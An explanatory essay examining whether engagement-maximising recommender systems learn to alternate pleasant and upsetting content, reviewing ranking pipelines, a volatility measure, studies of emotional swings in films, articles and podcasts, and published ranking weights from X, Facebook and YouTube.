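# How engagement-maximising recommender systems can learn to use emotional swings

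## What would it mean for a recommender system to learn emotional volatility?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees in a feed or list. According to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Amazon deployed the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted them mostly in the 2010s, and the main feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X now use them. Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, so they have good reason to build these systems to raise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and return visits.

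Engagement is a reward proxy, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers or users want. Anything that raises engagement can therefore end up in the feed, even if nobody wanted it there. If people stay longer when a feed alternates between pleasant and upsetting material, a system rewarded for keeping them there might learn to arrange the feed that way, even though no engineer wrote a rule telling it to. This idea is easy to confuse with the more familiar complaint that feeds favour outrage and other strong emotion.

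### How a feed comes together

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time somebody opens the app. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of researchers and industry practitioners, divides the process of choosing what to show into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation quickly selects items that might suit the user, using little computation. A ranking model then scores each candidate, and re-ranking finally adjusts the order for secondary reasons, such as keeping one author or type of post from crowding out the rest.

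X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to examine because it has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the version released in 2025. When a user opens the main feed, For You, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. A model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in each of fifteen ways. The notes to a newer release, which X (2026) published in May, list the responses that the later model predicts, including liking, replying, reposting, expanding a photo, watching a video, lingering on the post, and muting or blocking its author.

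The estimates then go into a single number. If *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of response *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight the platform puts on that response, the score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out, the two ingredients differ in kind. The probabilities are forecasts of what the user will do, whereas the weights express the platform's judgement of what each response is worth. People set the weights and can easily change them. The forecasts come out of training.

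The platform trains its model on records of past behaviour. Suppose someone watched a cooking clip to the end, skipped a political one and wrote an angry reply to a third. Each event becomes an example that pairs the information the system had (the user's history, the item, perhaps the time of day) with what the user did. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit such examples, and the platform then uses the model to predict responses to new items. Platforms have many examples to train on. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

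Users' responses to the resulting feed become new training data, sometimes almost at once. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company that launched TikTok, which drops the usual separation between training and serving phases so that the model can learn from users' feedback in real time. A model trained this way can learn only from responses to what earlier versions of the system showed. For example, it can learn how people react to a joke after a report of a disaster only if the feed has at some point put jokes after disasters. Most feeds are probably mixed enough for that to happen all the time by accident.

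How the system could learn to use the order of items is less obvious. The ranking model that X describes scores each candidate without access to the others, so a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. But the model takes the user's engagement history as an input, and that history grows with every response. A preference for contrast between successive items could therefore arise through the history, or at the re-ranking stage, without the model generating a whole sequence in advance.

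Engagement is the main factor in what these systems recommend, but not the only one. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, repeats a warning from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Safety filters and limits on repetition shape the feed too, and some platforms also use predictions of how users would answer a survey about an item.

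### Intensity and volatility

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how activating it is. The two vary separately, so anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. Excitement and contentment, both pleasant, differ in the same way.

Emotional volatility is how much and how often valence changes from one item, or one part of an item, to the next. It differs from emotional intensity, which is how strongly charged the items in a feed are, regardless of their order. Twenty furious posts in a row make an intense feed with almost no volatility. A feed that alternates between mildly cheering and mildly gloomy items changes valence at every step, even though no item is intense.

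The familiar complaint that recommender systems promote outrage is about the intensity of emotion, not alternation between emotions. Evidence that angry posts draw more replies supports that complaint, but it doesn't show that a system has learned to alternate, since a system that had learned only this would show one angry post after another. Intensity and alternation can also be hard to tell apart from outside. A system that favours emotionally charged posts of every kind will sometimes place a delightful post next to an infuriating one, and a user would feel the swing even though the system had no tendency to produce swings as such.

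*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) uses "emotional volatility" in a second sense, to mean rapid or oscillating shifts in the user's own emotional state. This can differ from volatility in the items, because a user may stay bored through an emotionally varied sequence or have mood swings unrelated to the feed. From here on, "volatility" refers to the items. The user's mood is part of what engineers call the user state, which includes everything about the user that affects their next response, such as tiredness and interests.

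### Putting a number on it

The most useful measure comes from research on stories. The marketing researchers Berger, Kim and Meyer, in *What Makes Content Engaging?*, adapted a measure of volatility from finance to films and articles. They divide a text into N parts and give each part a sentiment score sᵢ, the average pleasantness of its emotional words. They then take the difference between each part and the one after it, dᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ. Volatility is the standard deviation of those differences:

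volatility = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² ÷ (N − 1) ]

Here d̄ is the average difference, and N − 1 is simply the number of differences that N parts yield.

The same four items, two pleasant ones that score +1 and two unpleasant ones that score −1, can have different volatility depending on their order. In the order + + − −, the differences between consecutive scores are 0, −2 and 0, and their average is −2/3. The squared distances from that average are 4/9, 16/9 and 4/9, which add up to 8/3. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a volatility of about 0.94. In the order + − + −, the differences are −2, +2 and −2. Their average is again −2/3, but the squared distances add up to 32/3, so volatility doubles to about 1.89. The ordinary standard deviation of the four scores is 1 in both orders, which is why Berger and colleagues rejected it as a measure of volatility.

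| Scores in order | Differences | Average score | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0, −2, 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 1.89 |
| +½, −½, +½, −½ | −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, four half-strength items that alternate get the same score as four full-strength items in two blocks. The score can therefore rise because the order changes or because the items become more extreme, and a high score alone isn't enough to tell which. To show an effect of alternation, a study has to use the same items in each order, or at least control statistically for how emotional they are.

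Berger and colleagues chose this formula partly because it gives more weight to large changes, which they reasoned an audience is more likely to notice. Simply counting changes in direction would treat small and large changes alike. The average absolute difference between neighbouring parts would have worked nearly as well, since it correlated with the chosen measure at 0.99 in their film data.

The formula has limitations that matter more for feeds than for films. It measures only valence, so a move from anger to sadness hardly counts, even though arousal falls steeply. A slide from +1 to −1 at a constant rate scores zero, because every difference equals the average difference. The result also depends on the accuracy of the sentiment scores. For the films, these came from a word list and correlated at 0.66 with human readers' ratings on a sample of 200 passages. That is respectable for dialogue,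 but a word list would work much less well for a feed of short videos in which music and faces convey most of the feeling.

### What "not explicitly programmed" means

Facebook's feed in 2010 ran on a formula known as EdgeRank, in which engineers decided by hand that a photo, for example, should count for more than a line of text. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts this with the machine-learned system that replaced it. If photos held people's attention, the later model could learn that from the data, for some users and not others. A user might have noticed no difference, even though nobody had explicitly programmed the new system to prefer photos.

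Emotional alternation would be a learned strategy in the same sense if it appeared regularly in the system's choices because it raised the reward, without anyone having specified it. People would still have made most of the decisions that led to it, including which responses to predict and how to weight them, which data to train on, and which filters to apply. X claims to have eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from its ranking, but the same document describes weights, filters and a rule that lowers the scores of repeated authors. Such a rule could break up a run of gloomy posts from one account. Any resulting emotional swings would come from a written rule and would not be evidence of learning.

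Learning can also happen outside the model, because choosing between versions of a system can have the same effect as training it. Companies compare versions and, according to Moehring and colleagues, reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. If one version happens to alternate emotions more than another and keeps people longer, the team may well adopt it for the extra usage without knowing what caused it.

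The system does not need a concept of emotion to do any of this. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a toy example in which every video is funny, informative, both or neither, and every user likes one or both of those qualities. Matrix factorisation, a technique that came to prominence in a contest Netflix opened in 2006, uses only a table of who liked what. It recovers two hidden attributes that account for the pattern and uses them to predict how users will react to videos they haven't seen. The model represents each attribute as an unlabelled column of numbers, even though one of them is in effect "funny".

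Netflix's system seems to have learned race in a similar way. Black users complained that the service showed them film thumbnails featuring minor Black characters, and the company replied that it never asks users for their race. Both could be true, because viewing history correlates with race closely enough for a system to personalise by race without being given it. "Upsetting" and "soothing" could be hidden attributes too. A post's words, its author and the kinds of people who lingered on it would all correlate with them. On the user's side, fast scrolling or abandoned videos might correlate with mood. Jain and colleagues build on that assumption when they label heavy scrolling with little watching as "stressed", but their users are simulated and the labels are rules of thumb, so their work illustrates the idea without confirming it. A platform can also supply emotion directly, since Moehring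 and colleagues list sentiment among the properties of content that a ranking model may take as input. That would make the pattern easier to find, although the model would still not have been instructed to alternate between upsetting and soothing posts.

Saying that a recommender system learned emotional volatility describes where the pattern came from but doesn't determine who is to blame. A company that noticed the pattern in its own feed and left it alone would still have made a choice.

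### Three steps

To say that recommender systems have learned emotional volatility is to assert three things, each of which could fail while the others hold.

1. **Swings raise engagement.** Given comparable items, people respond more or stay longer when valence alternates. This is a claim about people, and one can test it with no recommender system in sight, as Berger and colleagues did when they linked volatility to higher film ratings and to further reading of online articles.

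2. **The training process can detect this.** The effect has to leave a trace in the data, in a form that the model's inputs can represent and the reward can credit. Individual behaviour is noisy. On most platforms, by the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's figures, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts a system recommends. Very large numbers of records can bring out small average effects all the same. Timing may be the harder problem, because if an upsetting item pays off only through what the user does several items later, a system that earns reward for the immediate response may give that item no credit.

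3. **Deployed systems have acted on it.** A simulation in which a system learns to alternate shows that such learning is possible, and leaves open whether any commercial feed has done it. Reading the published code will not settle the matter either. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 release contains neither the ranking model nor the live values of its thirty ranking weights, so the evidence has to come largely from what real feeds show to real people, and in what order.

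## Do emotional swings make people engage more?

Marketing researchers have studied the effects of emotional swings in films, news articles, podcasts and talks, and they generally find that audiences respond better to material that swings more. A better response can mean that someone gives a film a higher rating, reads one more paragraph of an article, or clicks on a video. A recommender system designed to keep people on a platform would learn a great deal from the reading and clicks, but little from the ratings.

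### Films and articles

Berger and colleagues applied their volatility formula to the English subtitles of 4,118 films. They split each film's subtitles into 100 overlapping segments of 500 words, then compared the film's volatility with its average rating on IMDb, where users score films from 1 to 10. More volatile films had higher ratings. The regression coefficient was 9.31 rating points per unit of volatility, with a standard error of 0.78. The standard deviation of volatility across films was only 0.02, so a film one standard deviation more volatile than average would rate about 0.19 points higher.

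Some of that difference comes from other things that volatile films have in common. The coefficient fell to 3.15, or about 0.06 rating points per standard deviation, once the researchers controlled for length, genre, release year, complexity of language, average valence, the emotional peak and the ending. They also controlled for the share of emotional words, a rough measure of intensity, and for how widely sentiment spread around its average regardless of order. Because the association remained after both of these controls, it is at least partly about sequence. Berger and colleagues describe this result as a one-point gain in rating for a 31.75% increase in volatility, but the coefficient is per unit of volatility, not per percentage change, so a one-point gain would take a rise of about 0.32 units, or about 16 standard deviations.

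Film series allow a stricter comparison because much of the cast and crew stays the same between instalments. Among 175 such films, the more volatile instalments again had higher ratings, although the estimate was imprecise. The association was strongest in thrillers and mysteries and much weaker in romances and documentaries, which is roughly what one would expect if people watch thrillers to be stirred up.

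Ratings come from people who say they have finished the film. The same researchers also have data on articles, which are closer to what a platform records. These data cover 647,171 occasions on which somebody opened one of 32,085 text-only articles on nine websites. At each paragraph, the researchers calculated the volatility of the text the reader had passed so far and checked whether it predicted scrolling on to the next paragraph. Higher volatility predicted continuing, but only weakly. With more than 40 controls, one extra unit of volatility was associated with 4.2% higher odds of continuing (the chance of going on divided by the chance of stopping). For a more realistic increase of one standard deviation, 0.38, the odds were 1.6% higher, which would take a reader's chance of continuing from 87% to about 87.2%.

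An effect this small could still matter to a platform with billions of such decisions, particularly as it applies again at each paragraph. A more serious limitation of the article data is that readers may have been responding to frequent changes of tone, or just to a wide range of tones in any order. Articles averaged fewer than ten paragraphs, and volatility correlated at 0.89 with the standard deviation of sentiment, so Berger and colleagues couldn't put both into the same model as they had for films.

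### Counting flips

In *How Should Content Creators Narrate Their Content?*, Ghasemi, Astvansh and Sepehri (2026) count emotional swings regardless of size. They score the emotional tone of each sentence in a transcript and record an "emotionality flip" whenever the scores stop rising and start falling, or the reverse. In one of their examples, six sentences score −0.05, 0.40, 0.18, 0, −0.31 and 0.34. The scores rise once, fall three times and then rise again, which makes two flips. Dividing by the number of sentences gives a flip ratio of 0.33. A move from delight to mild approval and back counts as much as a move from joy to horror and back, so a flip doesn't have to involve anything unpleasant.

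Ghasemi and colleagues calculated this ratio for 33,598 episodes from 50 popular podcasts on YouTube and for 3,381 TED talks, short public lectures available online. They measured engagement by adding up views, likes and comments for the podcasts, and views and comments for the talks. Their coefficients, 0.945 for podcasts and 0.828 for talks, imply that a rise of 0.1 in the flip ratio goes with about 10% more engagement with an episode and 9% more with a talk. They report instead that a 1% increase in flips goes with 157% more engagement with a podcast. This appears to be a mistake, because the coefficient implies 157% for a change from no flips to a flip at every sentence, which is impossible.

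Even the corrected figures are hard to interpret, because views probably make up most of the totals and people click on an episode before they hear how its mood develops. Emotional flips could still bring in viewers indirectly, if listeners share the episode or if YouTube's recommender system promotes episodes that people finish. If the recommender does promote them, the association would partly reflect that promotion as well as what people like.

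A high flip ratio is not evidence that anyone arranged the emotions in an episode, because sentences in random order would also produce one. If someone shuffled a transcript and no two neighbouring sentences had the same score, about two thirds of the sentences would produce a flip, since four of the six possible orders of any three different scores put the highest or lowest in the middle. An episode that Ghasemi and colleagues picked from the top tenth of their podcasts has a ratio of 0.66, almost exactly what shuffling would give. A low ratio can come from mood that builds gradually, but also from long neutral stretches, where every sentence scores zero and nothing flips. Episodes with many flips may therefore just have a larger share of sentences with some emotion. The researchers controlled for average emotional tone, but positive and negative sentences cancel out in an average. In further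 checks they controlled for the size of the changes and for volatility as Berger and colleagues define it, and the association remained, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The two teams' results also differ on whether the number of reversals matters. When Berger and colleagues counted changes of direction in films, they found no effect on ratings. They later separated changes that reversed direction from those that continued in the same direction, and both seemed to contribute. Higher film ratings therefore seem to go with larger changes, whereas in podcasts the number of reversals predicts engagement even when size is held constant. The difference in timescale may explain this, since a sentence takes a few seconds to say, while 500 words of film dialogue can take several minutes. It would be premature to treat the podcast result as a replication of the film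 result.

### The same scenes in a different order

Popular films and podcasts differ in too many ways for statistical controls to account for all of them, so both teams also ran experiments. In the cleanest one, Berger and colleagues changed only the order of events. They gave 142 people a film script to read about students who plan to steal concert tickets. The plan has four parts that happen at the same time, so the scenes make sense in any order. Two go well and two go badly. Some participants read the two good scenes together and the two bad ones together, while others alternated between good and bad. Within each group, some began with a good scene and others with a bad one, so that neither arrangement had an advantage from a happier ending.

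Readers of the alternating version rated how much they liked the film at 4.01 on a seven-point scale, against 3.41 for readers of the grouped version. They also found the plot more stimulating. They didn't find the order more natural or the plot more sensible, so neither of these explains why they liked it more. Readers showed the same preference for alternation in three repeats with other scripts.

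This is the strongest evidence that alternation itself can make a difference, because the words and their emotional intensity were the same in both versions. The size of the difference is uncertain. The samples were small, and all four results had *p*-values between 0.014 and 0.038, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a fifth experiment, with 168 participants, the overall effect fell just short of that threshold (*p* = 0.078).

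These results may not apply to feeds, because in the fifth experiment alternation had no effect on how long participants spent on each page, and time spent was unrelated to how much they liked the film. A recommender system trained on watching time would have learned nothing from this data about alternation or liking. The participants were paid and had agreed to read four scenes, so they had no particular reason to leave early. The experiment therefore doesn't show that swings fail to hold people, but it doesn't support the idea that they do.

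Ghasemi and colleagues used audio and larger groups. They played each of 801 people one of two real episodes from the same podcast, with flip ratios of 0.66 and 0.36. Listeners gave the episode with more flips an average of 5.24 for interest and liking, and the other 4.90. But the episodes differed in much more than their flips, and with only one of each kind, listeners may just have preferred one story to the other. The researchers then wrote two versions of a single story and had the same synthetic voice read both. The gap among 200 listeners was wider, at 4.91 to 4.14. Using one story and one voice removed differences in plot and delivery, but the researchers added flips by rewriting the text, which may have changed the choice of emotional words as well as their order.

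Not everyone responded to swings. In the fifth script experiment, alternation raised liking by almost a full point among people who said they enjoyed stimulation, and had no effect on those who didn't. Ghasemi and colleagues found a similar split using a questionnaire on "need for affect", which measures how much people seek out strong feelings. More flips raised engagement only among listeners above a certain score, who made up about 64% of the sample. A small average effect can therefore hide a larger one in some people, which a personalised feed can use if it identifies them.

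### Some emotions hold attention and others lose it

A swing towards unpleasant emotion could be towards anger, anxiety or sadness, and people react differently to each. *Linguistic Drivers of Content Consumption* (Berger, Moe and Schweidel, 2023) examined which emotions keep people reading. It used almost the same reading records as the volatility study, covering 649,129 openings of 35,448 articles. People were more likely to read on after paragraphs with more anxious language and, to a lesser degree, after angry ones. Sad language made them more likely to stop.

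The two studies share their data, so their results can be roughly compared. One standard deviation more anxious language raised the odds of reading the next paragraph by about 4.3%, while the same increase in sad language lowered them by about 3.5%. One standard deviation more volatility raised them by 1.6%. The models have different controls, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a system designed to keep people reading would gain more from anxious language than from volatility. It might gain still more from plain writing. The same researchers estimated that one standard deviation more anxious language made people about 14% more likely to finish an article, while shorter words and sentences made them about 25% more likely to finish.

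Berger, Moe and Schweidel confirmed in an experiment that the emotional words themselves could have this effect. They gave 278 people the opening of an article about a falling stock market and changed only a few words. In the three versions, investors were sad, anxious or angry, and they watched their savings dwindle helplessly, nervously or furiously. Participants then chose whether to read the rest or switch to something else. 80% chose to read on after the anxious version, 71% after the angry one and 52% after the sad one.

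That is a difference of 28 percentage points between two versions with almost the same valence. The volatility formula would give them nearly the same score, so "pleasant, then upsetting" is too vague to predict whether people will stay. A frightening headline after a funny video might keep people on a feed, while an obituary might make them leave, even if both sequences had the same volatility.

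### Why might swings work?

Arousal is the best-supported explanation. In the experiment with two real podcast episodes, Ghasemi and colleagues asked listeners how energised, surprised and curious they felt. Curiosity didn't differ between the episodes, but arousal and surprise were higher for the one with more flips. Each could statistically explain some of the difference in engagement, but when the researchers put both into one model, only arousal still did. The script experiments gave a similar result for how stimulating readers found the plot.

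Such mediation analyses are weaker than they look because the researchers did not assign arousal at random. Listeners heard an episode, then reported how excited they felt and how much they liked it. Someone who enjoyed the plot might well say the episode was exciting. Berger, Moe and Schweidel avoided part of this problem by arousing people before showing them an article. They asked 248 participants to write about a time when they had felt excited, hopeful or contented, then showed everyone the same paragraph of a neutral article about wireless charging. Those who had written about excitement were more interested in reading on (4.44 on a seven-point scale) than those who had written about contentment (3.57), with the hopeful group in between.

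This result is suggestive for feeds because the feeling came from one task and affected interest in another, unrelated one. An exciting video might likewise make the next, duller one more watchable. But this carry-over of mood doesn't require emotions to alternate. If only arousal matters, a system could do just as well by showing one exciting or infuriating item after another. The carry-over may also not last long. When Berger, Moe and Schweidel tested whether emotion built up over the course of an article, the best-fitting model had no build-up.

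Alternating between emotions becomes more useful if people get used to a feeling. Berger and colleagues compare this to eating a sandwich, where the first bite is delicious and the tenth much less so. The fifth cheerful scene in a row may have little effect, but the same scene after a gloomy one may feel cheerful again. This contrast explanation predicts the benefit of alternating pleasant and unpleasant material more specifically than the other explanations do. Berger and colleagues did not test it, because they asked people only for opinions of the film as a whole. A test would require asking how pleasant a given scene felt when it followed different scenes.

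A broader version of the same idea is that emotional swings relieve monotony. People tire of eating the same food and hearing the same music, and variety helps. Emotional variety may help too, but so might a change of subject, length or presenter, which a feed can offer without upsetting anybody. In the script experiments, every scene brought something new in both versions, so people's preference for alternation can't come from novelty of content, though it could come from novelty of mood.

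Surprise, by contrast, depends on what a person expects. A pleasant item may give more pleasure to someone who has come to expect unpleasant ones. This would favour swings, but irregular ones would work better than strict alternation, which users would soon learn to predict. Apart from the weak result for surprise in the podcast experiment, these studies provide little evidence about expectations. Uncertainty, which is related to surprise, doesn't seem to explain the preference for alternating scenes, since changing their order had no effect on how uncertain readers felt.

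People also compare feeds to slot machines. A gambler keeps pulling the lever because a win might come at any time, and a user keeps scrolling because the next post might be a good one. This is only an analogy. None of the experiments described here tested it, and it concerns unpredictable rewards rather than emotional swings. The gambler doesn't have to be distressed between wins, since ordinary losses are enough. If the comparison holds, it explains why a feed might scatter its best posts among dull ones, which needn't be upsetting.

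### Taking emotion out of a real feed

In all of this research, people were reacting to a single story or article. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on emotion in a feed, which involved 689,003 Facebook users. For one week, the researchers reduced the number of positive stories in some users' news feeds and negative stories in others' (Segelken and Shackford, 2014, news release). They then counted emotional words in those users' posts.

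The experiment became famous for showing that moods can spread through a social network. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. *Emotional Contagion*, from the social research textbook Bit by Bit, makes clear that these changes were small. Word counts are also a crude measure of how people feel.

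The researchers also reported a less famous finding that is more relevant to engagement, which they called a withdrawal effect. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, users who saw fewer positive or fewer negative posts were less likely to engage with Facebook later, for example by posting or liking. Both kinds of post seem to have helped keep people active, so a system rewarded for activity could have learned to keep showing both.

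This result is equally good evidence for swings and for intensity. Removing positive posts leaves a feed with less emotion and fewer changes between positive and negative. Either could have made people less active, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. According to PsyPost, Facebook's users used positive words in 47% of their posts and negative words in 22%, so their feeds must have contained plenty of accidental swings before the experiment altered them.

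A company could easily separate the effects of emotional intensity and alternation by showing the same posts in a different order, but it might be reluctant to publish the result. The Facebook experiment caused an outcry, partly because, as Bit by Bit explains, the users had agreed only to the site's ordinary terms of service.

### From one story to many items

A feed differs from a film in ways that could make swings either more or less effective. The scenes of a film belong to one story, so a defeat in the middle makes the victory at the end more satisfying because both happen to the same people. In a feed, a video of a house fire can be followed by an unrelated video of a puppy. Even in the script experiments, where the scenes could go in any order, readers were following one group of students with one aim. If swings work by giving a story its shape, they should do little to increase engagement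 with a series of unrelated posts.

On the other hand, Berger and colleagues suggest that volatility may matter more where people can easily stop, because it has more chances to keep them from stopping. People usually sit through a film once they have started it, but they can leave a feed at any moment. Volatility might also work without a story if its benefit comes from arousal, or from recovering after too much of one feeling.

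A feed of short videos can also change mood over shorter periods than Berger and colleagues set out to measure in films. They deliberately avoided very short segments, partly because a film that swung between extremes every few seconds "might exhaust the viewer". The scale they had in mind was one per cent of a film, or a little over a minute of a two-hour film. The 1,200 Instagram videos that Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied in *A Computational Model of Message Sensation Value in Short Video Multimodal Features* lasted about 40 seconds on average, and a user who skips most of them will see several in a minute.

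Xue and colleagues give some reason to take exhaustion seriously. They trained a model to predict how sensational viewers would find a video from features such as brightness, loudness and the number of cuts. Viewers did find higher-scoring videos more stimulating, but views, likes and comments were highest for videos with middling scores and lower at both extremes. One-minute videos did best with around 12 shots, while the overly sensational ones had about 24. The same pattern appeared in two other collections totalling 14,492 videos. These are correlations, and they concern how stimulating a single video is, not emotional swings or what the viewer saw before it. But if people have a limit for stimulation within one video, they may well have one for a whole session, and the swings that help a film could be too much in a feed.

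To answer the question, an experiment would show many users the same ten posts, grouped by mood for half the users and alternating in mood for the rest, and record when each person leaves. None of the studies above combines this control over arrangement with separate items and a choice to continue. The study of reordered scripts comes closest on arrangement, the wireless-charging article on separate items, and the stock-market article on the choice to continue.

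The studies do support the claim that people respond to emotional swings within an item. A recommender system can take advantage of this by recommending more videos with the emotional shapes that do well, without putting them in any particular order. Ghasemi and colleagues even advise platforms to supply their recommendation algorithms with flip scores for this purpose. Every item in the resulting feed could contain emotional swings, even if the order of the items were random. A system can gain from alternating between pleasant and upsetting items only if a person's response to one item depends on the mood of those before it.

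## What do deployed systems maximise, and where does that differ from what users want?

A recommender system can learn from a mood effect only if the effect changes something the platform measures. An extra minute of watching may count on one platform and an extra reply on another, but a user's regret the next morning usually isn't recorded. People decide how much weight each predicted response gets in the ranking score, and changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts without retraining the model.

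Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For post B the chances are 4% and 3%. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, the scores are

A = (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.005 × 13.5) = 0.1175

B = (0.04 × 0.5) + (0.03 × 13.5) = 0.425

Post B ranks first by a wide margin, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the weight of a like stayed at 0.5, the two posts would tie with a reply weight of 1.2.

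| Weight on a like | Weight on a reply | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.1175 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.075 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.05 |

Post A might be a friend's holiday photo and post B an insult to the user's home town. The calculation would be the same, because an angry reply adds as much to the score as a grateful one. The designers may have chosen the weight on replies to encourage conversation. But the model has learned which posts this user replies to, and if those are mostly insults, the weight will lead it to show the user more of them.

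### What X has published

The weights in the first row are real ones that Twitter (now X) published in 2023. Both Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* list them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains that the company kept the weights outside the code because it adjusted them often, and that it had updated the published file once. That update may be why *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, repeats a claim that a reply was worth 27 retweets, while the updated file makes it 13.5.

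The second row uses newer weights. X left the live values out of the new code it released in January and May 2026, but published them in August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to share elsewhere. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for marking a post "not interested", −58.8 for muting its author and −234 for reporting it.

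The weights multiply the chance that this viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it has received. X added a note the next day to correct readers who had quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on average the possibility of a report takes away less than half of what the possibility of a like adds. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), a marketing agency's reading of the code, cites a comment that the weights reflect how rare each action is as well as how much X values it. A weight of 5 for a reply therefore doesn't mean that X considers a reply ten times as good as a like.

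The negative weights can change which of two posts ranks higher. Under the August weights, post B leads post A by 0.095, but A would overtake it if the user were just 0.22 percentage points more likely to mark B "not interested". A provocative post can therefore do well only if it draws replies without leading many people to dismiss it.

X has also started to reward attention that users don't consciously give. The 2023 formula apparently didn't reward lingering on a post, which the Knight First Amendment Institute approved of because rewarding it would promote material that people can't help staring at. In the 2026 table that Foreground Digital compiled, time spent on a post has a weight of 0.004. If that weight applies to each predicted second, 20 more seconds would add as much to a post's score as a 16-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk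 just changed X's algorithm*, Musk then announced in October that X would rely less on likes, reposts and replies, and improve how it predicts viewing time.

None of these weights refers to emotion, and we can't tell from them whether anyone at X considered what kind of reply the formula would attract. But one written rule could create emotional swings by itself. After scoring, X reorders posts so that neighbouring ones are less alike, and Antipov notes that the company accepts a lower total score in return for variety. If posts with the same mood tend to count as similar, this step would separate them.

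### Facebook and the angry reaction

Facebook's score was more directly connected with emotion. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. To put this into practice, the company assigned points to each kind of interaction. According to leaked documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021), a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30.

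Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a "Like"* (2021) that from 2017, before the 2018 announcement, Facebook counted each of its new reactions, including "love", "sad" and "angry", as worth five likes. Facebook chose this weighting because posts that drew these reactions tended to keep people active. The formula rewarded strong emotion of almost any kind, not anger in particular, so it could produce emotional swings by accident.

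Employees suspected early on that the points for reactions might promote abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Hagey and Horwitz also reported that company researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage because such posts now reached more people. Tests on existing posts would not have revealed this shift, because it came from people learning the formula.

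Facebook cut the weight on the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Merrill and Oremus reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. For three years, then, the company had run the angrier of two feeds that were about equally engaging. The weight had apparently done harm without earning the company anything, which is a problem for any account in which platforms upset people because it is profitable.

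Facebook chose to reward emotional reactions. Some of its staff foresaw that this might go wrong, and the company later measured the damage. The documents cover how much anger the feed contained, but not the order in which posts appeared.

### YouTube's three measures

YouTube first ranked videos largely by how likely people were to click on them. This rewarded misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails, since a disappointed viewer's click counted as much as a satisfied one's. In 2012 the company changed its main measure to watch time. *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025) describes a noticeable fall in clickbait after the change. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately dropped by 20%.

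*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, explains how YouTube's model learned to predict watch time. They trained it on videos that people had been shown and had either clicked or ignored. They weighted each click by how long the person then watched, so a ten-minute viewing had ten times the influence of a one-minute viewing. Each ignored video had a weight of one. As a result, the odds the model learned for a video approximated its expected watch time. A click on a misleading thumbnail counted for little if the viewer left after five seconds.

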